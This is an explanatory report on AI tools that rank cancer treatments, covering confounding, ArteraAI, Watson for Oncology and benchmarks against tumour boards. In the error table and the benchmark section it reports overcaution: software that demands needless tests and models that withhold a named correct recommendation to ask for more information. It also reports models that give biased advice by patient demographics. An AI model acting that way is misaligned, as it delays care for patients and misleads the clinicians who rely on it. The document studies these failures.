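Standard errors measure only the uncertainty due to chance. A larger problem occurs when developers estimate treatment benefits from ordinary medical records, because doctors do not choose treatments at random. They tend to operate on patients who are fit enough for an operation, and fitter patients live longer anyway. Researchers call this confounding by indication, because the reason for choosing a treatment also affects the outcome.

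Suppose that 80% of fit patients and 40% of frail patients survive with either surgery or radiotherapy. A hospital has 100 patients of each kind. Surgeons operate on 80 of the fit patients and 20 of the frail ones, and the rest have radiotherapy. Of the 100 who have surgery, 64 fit and 8 frail patients survive, or 72%. Of the 100 who have radiotherapy, 16 fit and 32 frail patients survive, or 48%. A system that learned from these records would rank surgery first by 24 percentage points, even though the two treatments work equally well.

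That is why the formula contains do(a). The average outcome among patients who had surgery is not the same as the average outcome if surgeons operated on everyone like this patient. If the record describes fitness well, software can correct for it by comparing fit patients with fit patients and frail with frail, but it can't correct for something the surgeon noticed and never wrote down. The bias can also make a treatment look worse than it is, as when doctors save the strongest drug for the sickest patients and the drug then appears to do harm.

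*Artificial intelligence as treatment support in breast cancer* (Lukac, Putz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system exposed to this problem. Its developers used SEER, an American cancer registry, to predict survival with and without radiotherapy after removal of the breast, and turned the difference into a recommendation. But SEER records only limited information about each patient. If doctors withheld radiotherapy from women with serious heart disease and the registry did not record the disease, the system could overestimate how much radiotherapy extends life, because the women who received it had healthier hearts.

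HCC-STAR's most striking result has the same weakness. Using records from Chinese hospitals, Cui and colleagues estimated that median survival would be 51 months if patients followed the model's recommendations, compared with 29 and 32 months under two established staging schemes. Many patients had not received the recommended treatment, so the researchers assigned each of them the outcome of a patient who had. The model might, for example, recommend surgery for a man whose surgeon refused to operate because too little healthy liver would remain. If his record omits that reason, the calculation gives him the survival of someone strong enough for the operation. The researchers acknowledge the confounding and call the estimates illustrative rather than causal, so the extra 19 to 22 months are not evidence that the model's ranking is better.

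### Randomised evidence and the ArteraAI test

A randomised trial removes this bias by assigning treatments at random. But most trials report the average effect across all participants, and a personal ranking requires evidence that the effect differs between patients. A predictive marker can supply this evidence because it identifies who gains more from one treatment than from another. A prognostic marker can't, because it shows only who is likely to do badly, and those patients may do badly on every treatment.

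To test a predictive marker, researchers measure the treatment's effect separately in patients with and without the marker, and test whether the two effects differ by more than chance would explain. Statisticians call such a difference a treatment-by-marker interaction. A statistically significant effect in one group but not the other isn't enough, since that can happen just because one group is smaller.

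The ArteraAI Prostate Test, for example, analyses digital images of a man's biopsy together with clinical data to predict whether short-term hormone treatment would add much to radiotherapy. *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* (Spratt, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company Artera and academic researchers developed the test. They based the prediction of benefit on two trials. All the men in one trial had hormone treatment and none of the men in the other did, so differences between the trials could have been mistaken for effects of the hormones.

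The researchers dealt with this by finalizing the model before testing it on a separate trial, RTOG 9408, which had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone treatment. The table shows the estimated share of the 1,594 men whose cancer spread to distant parts of the body within 15 years.

| Test result | Radiotherapy alone | With hormone treatment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
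| Positive (543 men) | 14.4% | 4.0% | 10.5 points |
| Negative (1,051 men) | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.5 points |

The p-value for the interaction was 0.01, so if hormone treatment worked equally well in both groups, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. This supports a personalised order much better than any comparison of records does. The negative result is uncertain because the data are compatible with anything from a 3.7-point reduction in spread to a 2.8-point increase.

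The benefit also depends on which outcome is considered. Spratt and colleagues found no significant interaction for overall survival (p = 0.23) or for survival without distant spread (p = 0.31). The men had a median age of 71 at the start, so many would have died of other causes, which makes such differences hard to detect. The test can help a man who wants to avoid distant spread decide about hormones, but no one has shown that it identifies the men who will live longer because of them.

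In August 2026, Wegener, Ng and colleagues published *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy*, which reports interim results from 200 Australian men with intermediate-risk cancer. Each man and his doctor decided whether to use hormone treatment before seeing the test result, then decided again afterwards. The decision changed for 55 men (27.5%), and the number choosing hormone treatment fell from 74 to 25.

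The test indicated that 30 men would likely benefit from hormone treatment, but 17 of them went without it. Most of the men who refused had a low risk of distant spread to begin with. Treatment was refused by 12 of the 13 men with a ten-year risk below 3%, compared with 5 of the 17 with a risk between 3% and 10%. These refusals make sense because if hormone treatment cuts a 2.5% risk by two-thirds, it spares fewer than 2 men in 100, while all 100 have the side effects. A system that ranked by relative benefit would have put hormone treatment first for all 30.

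The study had no comparison group, and its organisers worked in partnership with Artera. They have not yet reported whether the men who skipped hormone treatment did worse. Radiotherapy doses are also higher now than in the trials used to develop the test, which may reduce the benefit of adding hormone treatment.

The predicted health gain for the average patient is small. *Cost-effectiveness of an artificial intelligence predictive model for guiding androgen deprivation therapy* (2026) simulated 15 years of outcomes and compared the test with giving hormone treatment according to NCCN risk groups. Using the test saved $12,296 per patient and added 0.01 quality-adjusted life years, or about four days in full health. The simulation took its values for each state of health from published literature, so a man who especially dreads the side effects might gain more than average.

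According to *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the software ArteraAI Prostate in July 2025 for prognosis, which is different from predicting who benefits from hormone therapy. American doctors can order the test that makes both kinds of prediction as a laboratory-developed test. Artera announced in August 2026 that a US registry of how the test affects decisions in routine care had enrolled its first patient, so results are some way off.

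The man from the first section has high-risk cancer, so the hormone prediction, which was developed for intermediate-risk disease, would not settle his case. Researchers have developed a related marker for long-term hormone treatment in high-risk men. *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer* (2026) describes this kind of evidence as promising but not fully ready for use, partly because it often comes from looking back at old trials. Artera also sells a test for men whose cancer has spread. It estimates their risk of dying of the cancer while taking a particular combination of drugs. That estimate may help a man plan, but doctors can't use it to rank the combination against an alternative.

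### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology was the best-known early commercial system for ranking cancer treatments. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it. The system extracted facts from the patient's record, asked the doctor to check them and add anything missing, and then listed treatments in green (recommended), amber (worth considering) or red (not recommended). It also ranked the options by statistics on disease-free survival, which is how long patients live without the cancer returning, and linked each one to published evidence.

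Watson's list of treatments relied heavily on one hospital's judgement, although it looked like a ranking by predicted benefit. *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) cites an evaluation in Thailand in which disagreements with Watson arose partly because local oncologists preferred non-American guidelines, especially for stomach cancer. IBM allowed for local guidelines and drug availability, but customising a list this way does not reveal which of the original preferences remain.

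In July 2018 the medical news outlet STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations from Watson. It also reported that the training had relied on small numbers of synthetic cases, which doctors had made up, rather than on real patient records. Synthetic cases can teach a system what its trainers would do, but they can't show whether the trainers were right, because an invented patient has no outcome. IBM later withdrew the product, and in 2022 it sold much of its health data business.

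By then Watson had also prompted an ethical debate about ranking. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argued that systems like it risk a return to paternalism if their value judgements are fixed and hidden. Watson's ranking put disease-free survival first for every patient. It showed information on side effects, but a patient who would trade some survival for fewer side effects could not change the ranking. McDougall called for "value-flexible" AI that responds to each patient's goals and prompts doctors to discuss them.

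Di Nucci and colleagues point out that Watson worked by producing its own answer to the question the doctor faced. They also distinguish between supporting a decision and making it, which fits the argument that Watson only advised and that doctors and patients still decided. But doctors could let Watson's answer barely influence the decision or almost entirely determine it. The distinction offers less protection when a team has three minutes for a patient and the answer is already on the screen.

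Machine learning might make treatment more personal by finding patterns across many patients, but this does not answer McDougall's objection, because better predictions improve only half of the formula. Even a perfect estimate of how many patients keep their speech after chemoradiation would not show how much a particular patient wants to keep hers. The objection applies equally, however, to a doctor or guideline panel that ranks by survival without saying so.

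Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, make the dispute measurable by comparing such systems with patient decision aids, the leaflets and websites that help people choose between treatments. Researchers judge these aids partly by value congruence, which is how well patients' choices match what they say matters to them. If patients whose doctors use a ranked list made choices that matched their values less well than other patients' choices did, that would be evidence for McDougall's worry.

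### Full rankings, tiers and unranked menus

A full ranking is the quickest format to read, but it needs the most evidence. To rank five treatments, a system needs good reasons to place each one above the next, and the larynx example shows how weak those reasons can be even with two treatments. A full ranking makes most sense when the list states which outcome determines the order, the differences between treatments are large compared with their uncertainty, and the patient's priorities are known or would not change the order.

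A system that sorts treatments into tiers can put several reasonable ones in one group and clearly unsuitable ones in another without claiming to know which reasonable one is best. This suits the common situation in which there is enough evidence to rule some treatments out but less to choose among the rest. Watson grouped treatments by colour but also ranked them, which gave up part of this advantage. Tiers can also make two nearly identical treatments look very different, as when a score of 0.50 earns a place in the top group and 0.49 does not, so the team needs to know who set the boundary and why.

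An unranked menu leaves the most room for the patient's values, but it can leave out information the team needs about how the options differ. For the man with prostate cancer, a menu would present hormone treatment alone as equal to surgery, although only surgery offers a chance of cure. The first item may also attract more attention, even if the order is alphabetical. Showing the expected outcomes and their uncertainty beside each option would help with both problems.

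For most preference-sensitive decisions, a sensible default would be to group the options into tiers and leave each tier unordered until someone has asked the patient what matters to them. The larynx patient's list would show surgery and chemoradiation together in the top tier, with the survival and speech figures for each. It could include a note that surgery comes first only for someone who values a point of survival more than 13 points of natural speech.

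## Errors in the list and how easily they are noticed

A treatment list can have errors other than naming a bad drug. The table sorts the errors into nine kinds and gives an invented example of each. The last column assumes a team of specialists who know the disease well but have only a few minutes for the patient.

| Error | Example | Likely harm | Would the team notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable option omitted | The list for a woman whose myeloma has returned leaves out a recently approved drug | She misses a chance of remission | Only if someone already has the drug in mind |
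| Unsuitable option included | Cisplatin appears on the list of a patient with failing kidneys | Further kidney damage | Usually, if the kidney result is in front of them |
| Right options in the wrong order | Hormone treatment alone comes above radiotherapy for a man fit enough for a cure | The discussion starts from the weaker option | Yes if the options differ a lot, rarely if they are close |
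| Wrong sequence or intent | The list puts surgery first for a tumour that chemotherapy should shrink beforehand | The surgeon cannot remove all of the cancer | Yes if a surgeon who specialises in that organ is present |
| Misread case | The software takes January's scan for the latest one and misses the spread that appeared in March | Treatment for the wrong stage | Only if someone opens the March report |
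| Outdated or unavailable treatment | The first option is a drug that its maker has withdrawn | Delay, and disappointment if the patient has heard of it | Usually, at the latest when the pharmacy tries to order it |
| Rigid guideline adherence | The list for a frail woman of 88 gives the standard chemotherapy for her stage | Side effects that outweigh the benefit | Yes if somebody present has met her |
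| False confidence | The list assumes spread to the liver when the scan report says only that it is possible | The team skips the biopsy that would settle the question | Often not, because the list doesn't show the doubt |
| Needless refusal | The software asks for more tests although the record contains enough to decide | A week's delay | Yes, at once |

The kinds of error overlap. For the woman whose kidney result was on a scanned page, the missing result led to both an unsuitable option and false confidence.

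### Why omissions are the hardest to notice

A bad option on the list is easier to notice than a missing one. A team member who reads "cisplatin" thinks of the kidneys and looks for the patient's kidney function result, but an omission gives the team nothing to check. Every listed option may be reasonable, with accurate reasons and relevant citations. To notice the omission, a specialist has to build a list from memory and compare the two, which is much of the work the software was supposed to save.

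The harm from leaving a better drug off the list is also harder to trace afterwards. If a patient reacts badly to the wrong drug, somebody will probably investigate. But a patient who never hears of a better drug may do a little worse, as many people with the same cancer do, so nobody has a reason to check the list.

Developers could expose some omissions by having the software list the treatments it rejected, with a reason for each. A specialist could then object to any reason that was wrong. This would not help with treatments the software never found.

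### What specialists found in myeloma answers

In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, Zhai, Bar and colleagues (2025) tested five systems on 50 clinical scenarios in multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells in the bone marrow. Myeloma is a demanding test because new drugs for it arrive quickly. Three of the systems were general models from 2024: OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The other two were Myelo, a chatbot that retrieves documents about myeloma, and HopeAI, an agent that collects and pools trial results. Three specialists marked the answers without knowing which system had written them.

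In three scenarios the cancer had returned after treatment that targeted BCMA, a protein on myeloma cells. Talquetamab, which targets a different protein, was a suitable option, but all five systems frequently left it out. The people marking the lists noticed the omission because they specialised in myeloma. A general oncologist in a hospital without a myeloma specialist would be much less likely to notice it.

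A reader could see other errors in the list itself. Three systems suggested teclistamab or elranatamab for patients who had received two or three previous treatments, although American regulators had approved these drugs only for patients who had received at least four. Every system except HopeAI recommended belantamab mafodotin in at least one answer, although the drug's maker had withdrawn it from the market at the time.

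Some answers contained suitable drugs but a poor plan for using them. Answers from four systems did not address the implications of giving a second treatment against the same target as the first. Answers from two did not adequately cover bridging therapy, which controls the disease while a laboratory turns the patient's immune cells into a CAR-T treatment.

The specialists who marked the answers found invented or unsupported information in 3.3% to 10% of them, depending on the system, but considered only 2.7% to 25.3% ready for clinical use without editing. (The paper's summary table gives 7% to 33% for readiness.) A team that checked a list only for made-up statements would therefore miss most of what the specialists wanted to change.

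HopeAI scored best, but one of the researchers works for the company that makes it. In 64% of the scenarios, the markers disagreed about whether its answers were ready for use. The paper dates all the answers to June 2024, although OpenAI did not release o1-preview until that September. These problems make the scores a poor guide to which system is better. The individual drug errors are more reliable evidence, since anyone can check them against the approval records.

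### Mistaking a possible cure for palliative care

Surgeons can remove some pancreatic cancers straight away and can never remove others. Other tumours touch or surround major blood vessels and might become removable if chemotherapy shrinks them first. Chemotherapy given for this purpose is called neoadjuvant, and its aim is still a cure. Palliative chemotherapy can involve similar drugs, but it aims to prolong life and control symptoms.

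In *AI-assisted tumor board decision-making in pancreatic oncology*, Mergen, Busch and colleagues (2026) gave LLaMA 3.3 70b the records of 42 newly diagnosed patients in Munich and had it choose between surgery, neoadjuvant chemotherapy and palliative treatment for each. The model is considerably older than the best of late 2026. With either of the two best prompts, it agreed with the tumour board in 33 cases (78.6%), but it identified none of the seven patients for whom the board had chosen neoadjuvant chemotherapy.

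This is hard to see in the overall score because the group is small. A system that could never recommend neoadjuvant chemotherapy would still score 83% if it got everyone else right.

The researchers examined each disagreement under one of those prompts. The model recommended palliative treatment for four of the seven patients. One of the four had a tumour that completely surrounded several major arteries and veins but had not spread to other organs. The board planned chemotherapy to try to make an operation possible, whereas the model's answer was that the surgeon would never be able to remove the whole tumour. Another had spots in the spleen and lung that might have been metastases (secondary tumours), and the model gave them as a reason for palliative treatment.

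The model recommended going straight to surgery for two more patients, largely because their tumours were fairly small and seemed confined to the pancreas. For the seventh patient, it recommended further diagnosis without choosing a treatment.

A pancreatic surgeon would probably object to all of these answers. The danger is greater in a hospital that has no such surgeon and is deciding whether to refer the patient to one that does. If the list shows "palliative", the hospital may never refer the patient.

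The model chose a treatment intended to cure in only one case where the board had not. It chose surgery for a patient whose tumour was wrapped around more than half of a major vein that the board considered impossible to reconstruct.

The model also chose palliative treatment for a patient with two suspicious spots in the liver, although the board had chosen surgery. The researchers' explanation is that the model applied a simple rule, that suspected spread means palliative care, while the board followed a specific protocol. This is an example of rigid adherence to guidelines, though a different board might also have chosen palliative treatment. Some of the hospital's patients were in studies that offered neoadjuvant treatment despite limited spread, so the hospital's decisions were not always typical.

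### Missing facts and difficult records

*Analysis of Large Language Model Decision Making* (Buonaiuto, Caltavituro and colleagues, 2026) measured how much one test result affected GPT-4o's advice on whether 844 patients with early breast cancer should have chemotherapy as well as hormone treatment. All the patients had taken Oncotype DX, a genetic test of the tumour that helps predict whether chemotherapy is worthwhile. Without the result, GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians on 68% of patients in one group and 70% in another. With the result, agreement rose to 93% and 90%.

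The clinicians needed the result too. In the larger group, they recommended chemotherapy for 58% of patients before seeing it and 24% afterwards. A breast cancer team expects to see this result and would notice if it was missing. Other gaps are less obvious, such as missing information about patients' other illnesses. The researchers gave GPT-4o none of this information, and they acknowledge that this may have limited its ability to recognise people who were unfit for chemotherapy.

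They also found at least one faulty reference in up to 28% of cases, usually a citation on the right topic that did not fit the patient's situation. They found no hallucinations in the treatment recommendations themselves, so a bad citation is a reason to check further but doesn't prove that the treatment is wrong.

Misreading becomes more likely as the record grows. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* points out that each decision in myeloma depends on years of earlier treatments and responses, scattered across partly contradictory documents. Teams benefit most from a summary when the record is this long and scattered, which is also when they have the least time to check it.

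Published error rates may understate this problem because researchers often choose cases with complete information. *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team* (2026) compared a chatbot with a pancreatic cancer team on 125 of the 269 cases the team had discussed. All 125 had enough information for a standard prompt, and the researchers warn that the other 144 may have been more ambiguous or complex.

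### Models that commit too early or not at all

More recent models still err in both directions. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them in May 2026. (A different Zhang and colleagues built the gastrointestinal system.) Their benchmark has 2,005 questions, of which 1,586 come from NCCN guidelines for 69 types of cancer and 419 from published case reports of colorectal cancer. Each guideline question describes a patient at one decision point and asks for the next step. For about 84% of the guideline questions, the expected answer was to ask for more information before acting.

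GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview committed too early on about 21% of the guideline questions, either by acting when they should have asked for information or by choosing a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible. The other seven models did this on 4% to 8% of them.

In 3% to 9% of questions, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final answer did not recommend it. The most cautious models made this error most often. For example, when a guideline allowed two or three equally acceptable drug combinations, a model might name the right one and then ask for more information. A team would notice at once that a recommendation was missing, but it might not notice a premature one, because the list would look finished.

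A high score did not guarantee safety either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on the guideline questions, but in 6% of the colorectal cases it recommended at least one drug that the reference answer ruled out, the highest rate of the nine.

### Why a second model may miss the same error

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 37.2% of the guideline questions fully correctly. On 35.7% of them, none of the nine models did. If the models had failed independently of one another, the chance of all nine missing a question would be the product of their separate failure rates:

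0.628 × 0.675 × 0.678 × 0.682 × 0.685 × 0.698 × 0.723 × 0.770 × 0.842 ≈ 0.04

So independent models would have left about 4% of the questions unsolved, roughly one-eighth of the actual figure.

The shared failures were most common when the patient needed a different part of the guidelines. For example, when breast cancer spreads to the brain, the relevant advice is in the section on brain metastases, and the next drug on the breast cancer pathway may be irrelevant. On 77% of the questions that required moving to another section of the same guideline, no model was fully correct, compared with 22% of the questions that required choosing between options on the same pathway. This kind of error could make the whole list unsuitable, because every option would come from the wrong section.

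The 35.7% is probably too high. It counts questions that none of the nine models answered fully correctly, but all nine were outright wrong on only nine questions. Many of the other answers earned partial credit, although usually very little. A program marked the answers by comparing them with the expected content, so an overly strict rule could fail all nine models at once. Two oncologists who reviewed a sample agreed with 93% of the program's verdicts, but their disagreements were about whether answers were partly or fully correct, the distinction on which the 35.7% depends.

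Faulty reference answers seem a less likely explanation, even though a language model helped to write the questions. Two other oncologists checked 80 of the questions that no model had solved, and both judged the reference answer wrong in only two. The models had no search tools or library of guidelines, which might have helped them find the right section. The newest model tested dates from April 2026, so later models may do better.

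Even with these reservations, the results are a warning to any hospital that plans to have one model check another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully solved 34.2% of all 2,005 questions. Adding Minimax M2.7, the model that solved the most questions Claude had missed, raised the share solved by at least one of the two to 45.3%. Minimax's scores imply that it solved roughly 30% of all the questions, but it solved only about 17% of those Claude had missed. At least one of the nine models solved 57.9% of the questions, but a team could benefit from that only if it knew which answer to believe.

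Disagreement between two models gives the team a reason to look harder, but agreement is weak reassurance because both may have missed the same drug, as all five myeloma systems tended to do with talquetamab. A check that works differently is likely to be more independent. For example, neither a pharmacist nor a fixed rule that requires a kidney result before cisplatin depends on what a language model learned in training.

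### Different answers for the same patient

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same record can produce different lists on different runs. For one of their prompts, Mergen and colleagues ran the model seven times on each patient and used the majority answer. This reduces the variation, but their paper doesn't report how often the seven runs disagreed. A doctor who runs such software only once couldn't tell whether another run would give the same answer.

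There is better evidence that the wording of the prompt matters. On the same 30 pancreatic patients, the model agreed with the board in 86.7% of cases when the prompt defined the task and the three treatments in detail, and in 56.7% when the prompt included worked examples. The examples helped the model find all three neoadjuvant patients in this group, but the model also wrongly assigned 12 others to neoadjuvant chemotherapy.

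Updating a model can also change its answers. In the 69-cancer benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro was fully correct on 23.0% of the guideline questions and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 15.8%. The older model stopped with a request for more evidence 155 times and the newer one 4 times. If a supplier made this switch overnight, a hospital could get a different list for the same patient record.

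Recommendations can also change with traits that should make no difference. In a 2025 study summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with different social characteristics but identical clinical information. They collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for others. They were also more likely to recommend advanced scans for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, so comparing one model's output with another's would have been a poor check on this too.

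Demographic bias is not limited to emergency cases, which are very different from ranking cancer treatments. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models on several clinical tasks, including treatment decisions, and found that their answers differed by patients' sex, ethnicity, income and insurance. Answers from one model, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication. A systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025), found that gender and racial biases were particularly common, and that changes to the prompt and other corrections showed some promise.

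Some of these traits can properly affect a plan. A homeless patient may need somewhere to stay during four weeks of radiotherapy, and the team should know that. But the system should not drop radiotherapy from the list without an explanation. The team would see only the list for the patient as described, and that list could look ordinary. To find the bias, somebody has to run the same case again with the trait changed.

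### When a drug company pays to shape the advice

Advice can also be wrong because someone paid to bias it. In January 2020, Practice Fusion, an American supplier of electronic health records, agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* explains that the company had asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and had promised a good return on the investment. The opioid maker's marketing department provided the money and helped to design the alert.

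The Department of Justice's later announcement, *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty*, identified the drug company as Purdue Pharma and added that doctors saw the alerts as objective medical guidance. Purdue admitted conspiring with Practice Fusion to break the law against kickbacks, according to the department's *Purdue Pharma LP Pleads Guilty*.

Practice Fusion admitted the opioid scheme. The civil settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored arrangements, but the claims about those remain allegations. The Department of Justice alleged that drug companies had helped to select the guidelines behind the alerts and to set the criteria for when a doctor would receive one, and had sometimes drafted the wording.

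These alerts predate the current language models, but a sponsor could influence a ranked list in the same way and with less risk of discovery. Moving a drug from third place to first among several reasonable options requires no false statement, and the citations could all be accurate. A team reviewing one patient's list would find nothing to object to, because the pattern would appear only across many patients or in the contract between the supplier and the sponsor. Practice Fusion's agreement with prosecutors required it to publish documents about the scheme and to have an independent organisation review and approve any sponsored alert before use.

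## What agreement with a tumour board shows

The most common way to test a system that recommends treatment is to give it cases that a tumour board has already discussed and count how often the two agree. The test is easy to run because hospitals already have the board's decisions on file, and it puts no patient at risk. The result, usually a single percentage, depends on what the researchers count as agreement, and it indicates the quality of the system's recommendations only to the extent that the board's own decisions were good.

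### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the number of matching cases divided by the total. Some cases would match by chance. Suppose a board recommends radiotherapy for 90% of its patients, and a program recommends it for 90% chosen at random. On average, both will recommend it in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and neither will in 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they will agree 82% of the time by chance.

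Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance, so the random program would score 0 despite its 82%. Researchers calculate chance agreement from how often each side recommends each option. They conventionally call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 moderate and one between 0.61 and 0.80 substantial, but these labels have no clinical meaning.

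Tini, Novi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy*, report both measures. They took 101 consecutive patients with tumours of the brain or nervous system, whom an Italian hospital's board discussed between May 2024 and May 2025, and asked ChatGPT-4 whether each should have radiotherapy. It agreed with the board in 76% of cases, with a kappa of 0.606. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement that these two figures imply:

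(0.76 − 0.606) ÷ (1 − 0.606) ≈ 0.39

A chance agreement of 39% is too low to be right. On a yes-or-no question, it can fall below 50% only if one side recommends the treatment for most patients and the other for fewer than half. ChatGPT-4 and the board disagreed on 24 patients. The model alone recommended radiotherapy for 18 of them and the board alone for 6, so the model recommended it for only 12 more patients than the board did. With a gap that small, chance agreement can't be lower than about 49% and kappa can't be higher than about 0.53, so the agreement the researchers call substantial is moderate at best. They may have calculated kappa from a different table or made a mistake.

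Dogan, Bartin and colleagues (2025), in *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards*, made a different error. They compared ChatGPT-4.0 (which their paper also calls 4o) with the board of a Turkish hospital on 100 new patients between November 2024 and January 2025. The paper gives a concordance of 76.4% and a kappa of 0.764, and it would be a remarkable coincidence for the two to have the same digits. The paper's own table of decisions settles the matter. The model and the board both chose chemotherapy or other treatment before surgery for 35 patients, immediate surgery for 31, further tests for 11 and some other matching option for 7. That makes 84 matches, or 84% agreement. Chance agreement, from how often each side chose each option, is about 32%:

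(0.84 − 0.32) ÷ (1 − 0.32) ≈ 0.76

So the kappa is correct, and the 76.4% is that same kappa wrongly written as a percentage. The mistake makes the model look worse than it was, since the researchers discuss "the remaining 23.6%" of cases when only 16% were mismatches. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (Liu, Wang and He, 2026), a review of 29 studies, repeats the 76.4%, and its headline range of 62% to 76% appears to take its upper end from that figure.

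*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse and reports plain proportions in a column headed "kappa". For example, 8 matches among 14 women appear as a kappa of 0.57. The researchers argue that with so many possible treatments, chance agreement is close to zero, so kappa nearly equals the plain proportion. That would be true if boards used all the options about equally, but a few options usually account for most decisions, as treatment before surgery and immediate surgery did in the Turkish study.

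### How the endpoint sets the score

A system may reach 95% agreement rather than 76% because it was asked an easier question. In *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team*, ChatGPT-5.2 matched a pancreatic cancer team in 119 of 125 cases (95.2%). A match required only that it pick the same one of five broad categories of initial management. The researchers did not score the choice of drugs, the dose or the order of treatments.

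The stage of the disease alone often determines the broad category of treatment. The model matched the team on all 22 patients whose cancer had spread and all 38 whose tumours were borderline for surgery. The researchers did not test a simple flowchart based on stage, so it is unclear whether the model did better than one. They describe the 95.2% agreement as an upper bound for such a coarse measure, and the 144 cases they left out may have been harder. If the model had agreed with the team on half of those cases, overall agreement would have been 71%.

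The effect of the categories is clearest when researchers score the same answers twice. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Birsin and colleagues of 179 patients with stage II colon cancer. ChatGPT-5 and the team each chose between observation, a milder chemotherapy and a stronger one containing oxaliplatin, and they agreed in 70.4% of cases (κ = 0.542). When the researchers merged the two kinds of chemotherapy, agreement rose to 91.1% (κ = 0.719), because about 37 of the 53 disagreements had been over which chemotherapy to give and now counted as agreement. Those disagreements would still matter to the patients, because oxaliplatin can cause lasting nerve damage and the model tended to recommend the stronger treatment.

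The agreement found in neuro-oncology would also be lower if the comparison covered more detail of each treatment. ChatGPT-4 and the human experts both recommended radiotherapy in 45 cases, but they chose the same area to treat in only two-thirds of them. Their doses were reasonably close in 82% of the 44 cases that Tini and colleagues could compare.

The table compares the pancreatic study with four others. The colorectal figures come from *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, the lung figures from *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (2026) and the gastrointestinal figures from Krollmann and colleagues. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes the study from a cancer hospital in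 Hyderabad, India.

| Study | Model | Published | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic, 125 cases | ChatGPT-5.2 | June 2026 | Same choice among five broad categories | 95.2% |
| Colorectal, 300 cases | Gemini 2.5 with guidelines | May 2026 | Same choice among six categories | 85.0% |
| Colorectal, same cases | MedGemma 27B without guidelines | May 2026 | Same choice among six categories | 70.3% or 73.5%, depending on the settings |
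| Lung, 100 cases | GPT-5-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 | 2026 | Experts' grades from 1 to 5 | GPT-5-Thinking 4.8 to 4.9, DeepSeek-R1 4.5 to 4.6, board 4.1 to 4.3 |
| Hyderabad, 106 cases, 21 tumour sites | GPT-4 or GPT-5 | 2026 | Agreement on the main question | Full 54.7%, partial 33.0%, none 12.3% |
| Gastrointestinal, 30 cases | GPT-5.4 Thinking with guidelines | 2026 | Full match with the German guideline | Model 70%, board 70% |

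All of these studies concern cancer, so they don't show how a model would compare with, say, a team of heart specialists.

The Hyderabad result is also quoted as 71%. The researchers gave 2 points for full agreement and 1 for partial agreement, and the average of 1.42 is 71% of the maximum. Reading 71% as the share of cases in full agreement would overestimate that share by 16 percentage points. Partial agreement did not always mean that the model's answer was worse. The assessors preferred the model's partly matching answer in 19.8% of all cases and the board's in 13.2%.

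In the colorectal study, agreement varied widely between treatments, which the overall percentage does not show. MedGemma matched the board on about 92% of the patients for whom the board had chosen chemotherapy before or after surgery, but on only 11% or 22% of those for whom it had chosen surgery or a similar procedure. Because 72% of the patients were discussed after an operation, the score mostly reflects decisions about what to do after surgery. A hospital that wanted help deciding whom to operate on would learn little from it.

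Two senior board members also rated the safety of each answer without knowing which model had written it. They judged 83.7% of Gemini's answers safe, compared with about 62% of MedGemma's. These ratings provide information about safety that agreement alone can't. But the raters belonged to the board whose decisions served as the reference standard, so they may have been inclined to consider their usual choices safe.

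The lung study used ratings instead of measuring agreement. Two oncologists from other hospitals graded the advice without being told its source, and they rated GPT-5-Thinking above the board. The comparison is not quite fair, because the model's grade was the average of its marks for scans, pathology and treatment, while the board received one overall mark. Such a scale is also likely to favour a model that writes out a full checklist over a busy board, which may record only its conclusion.

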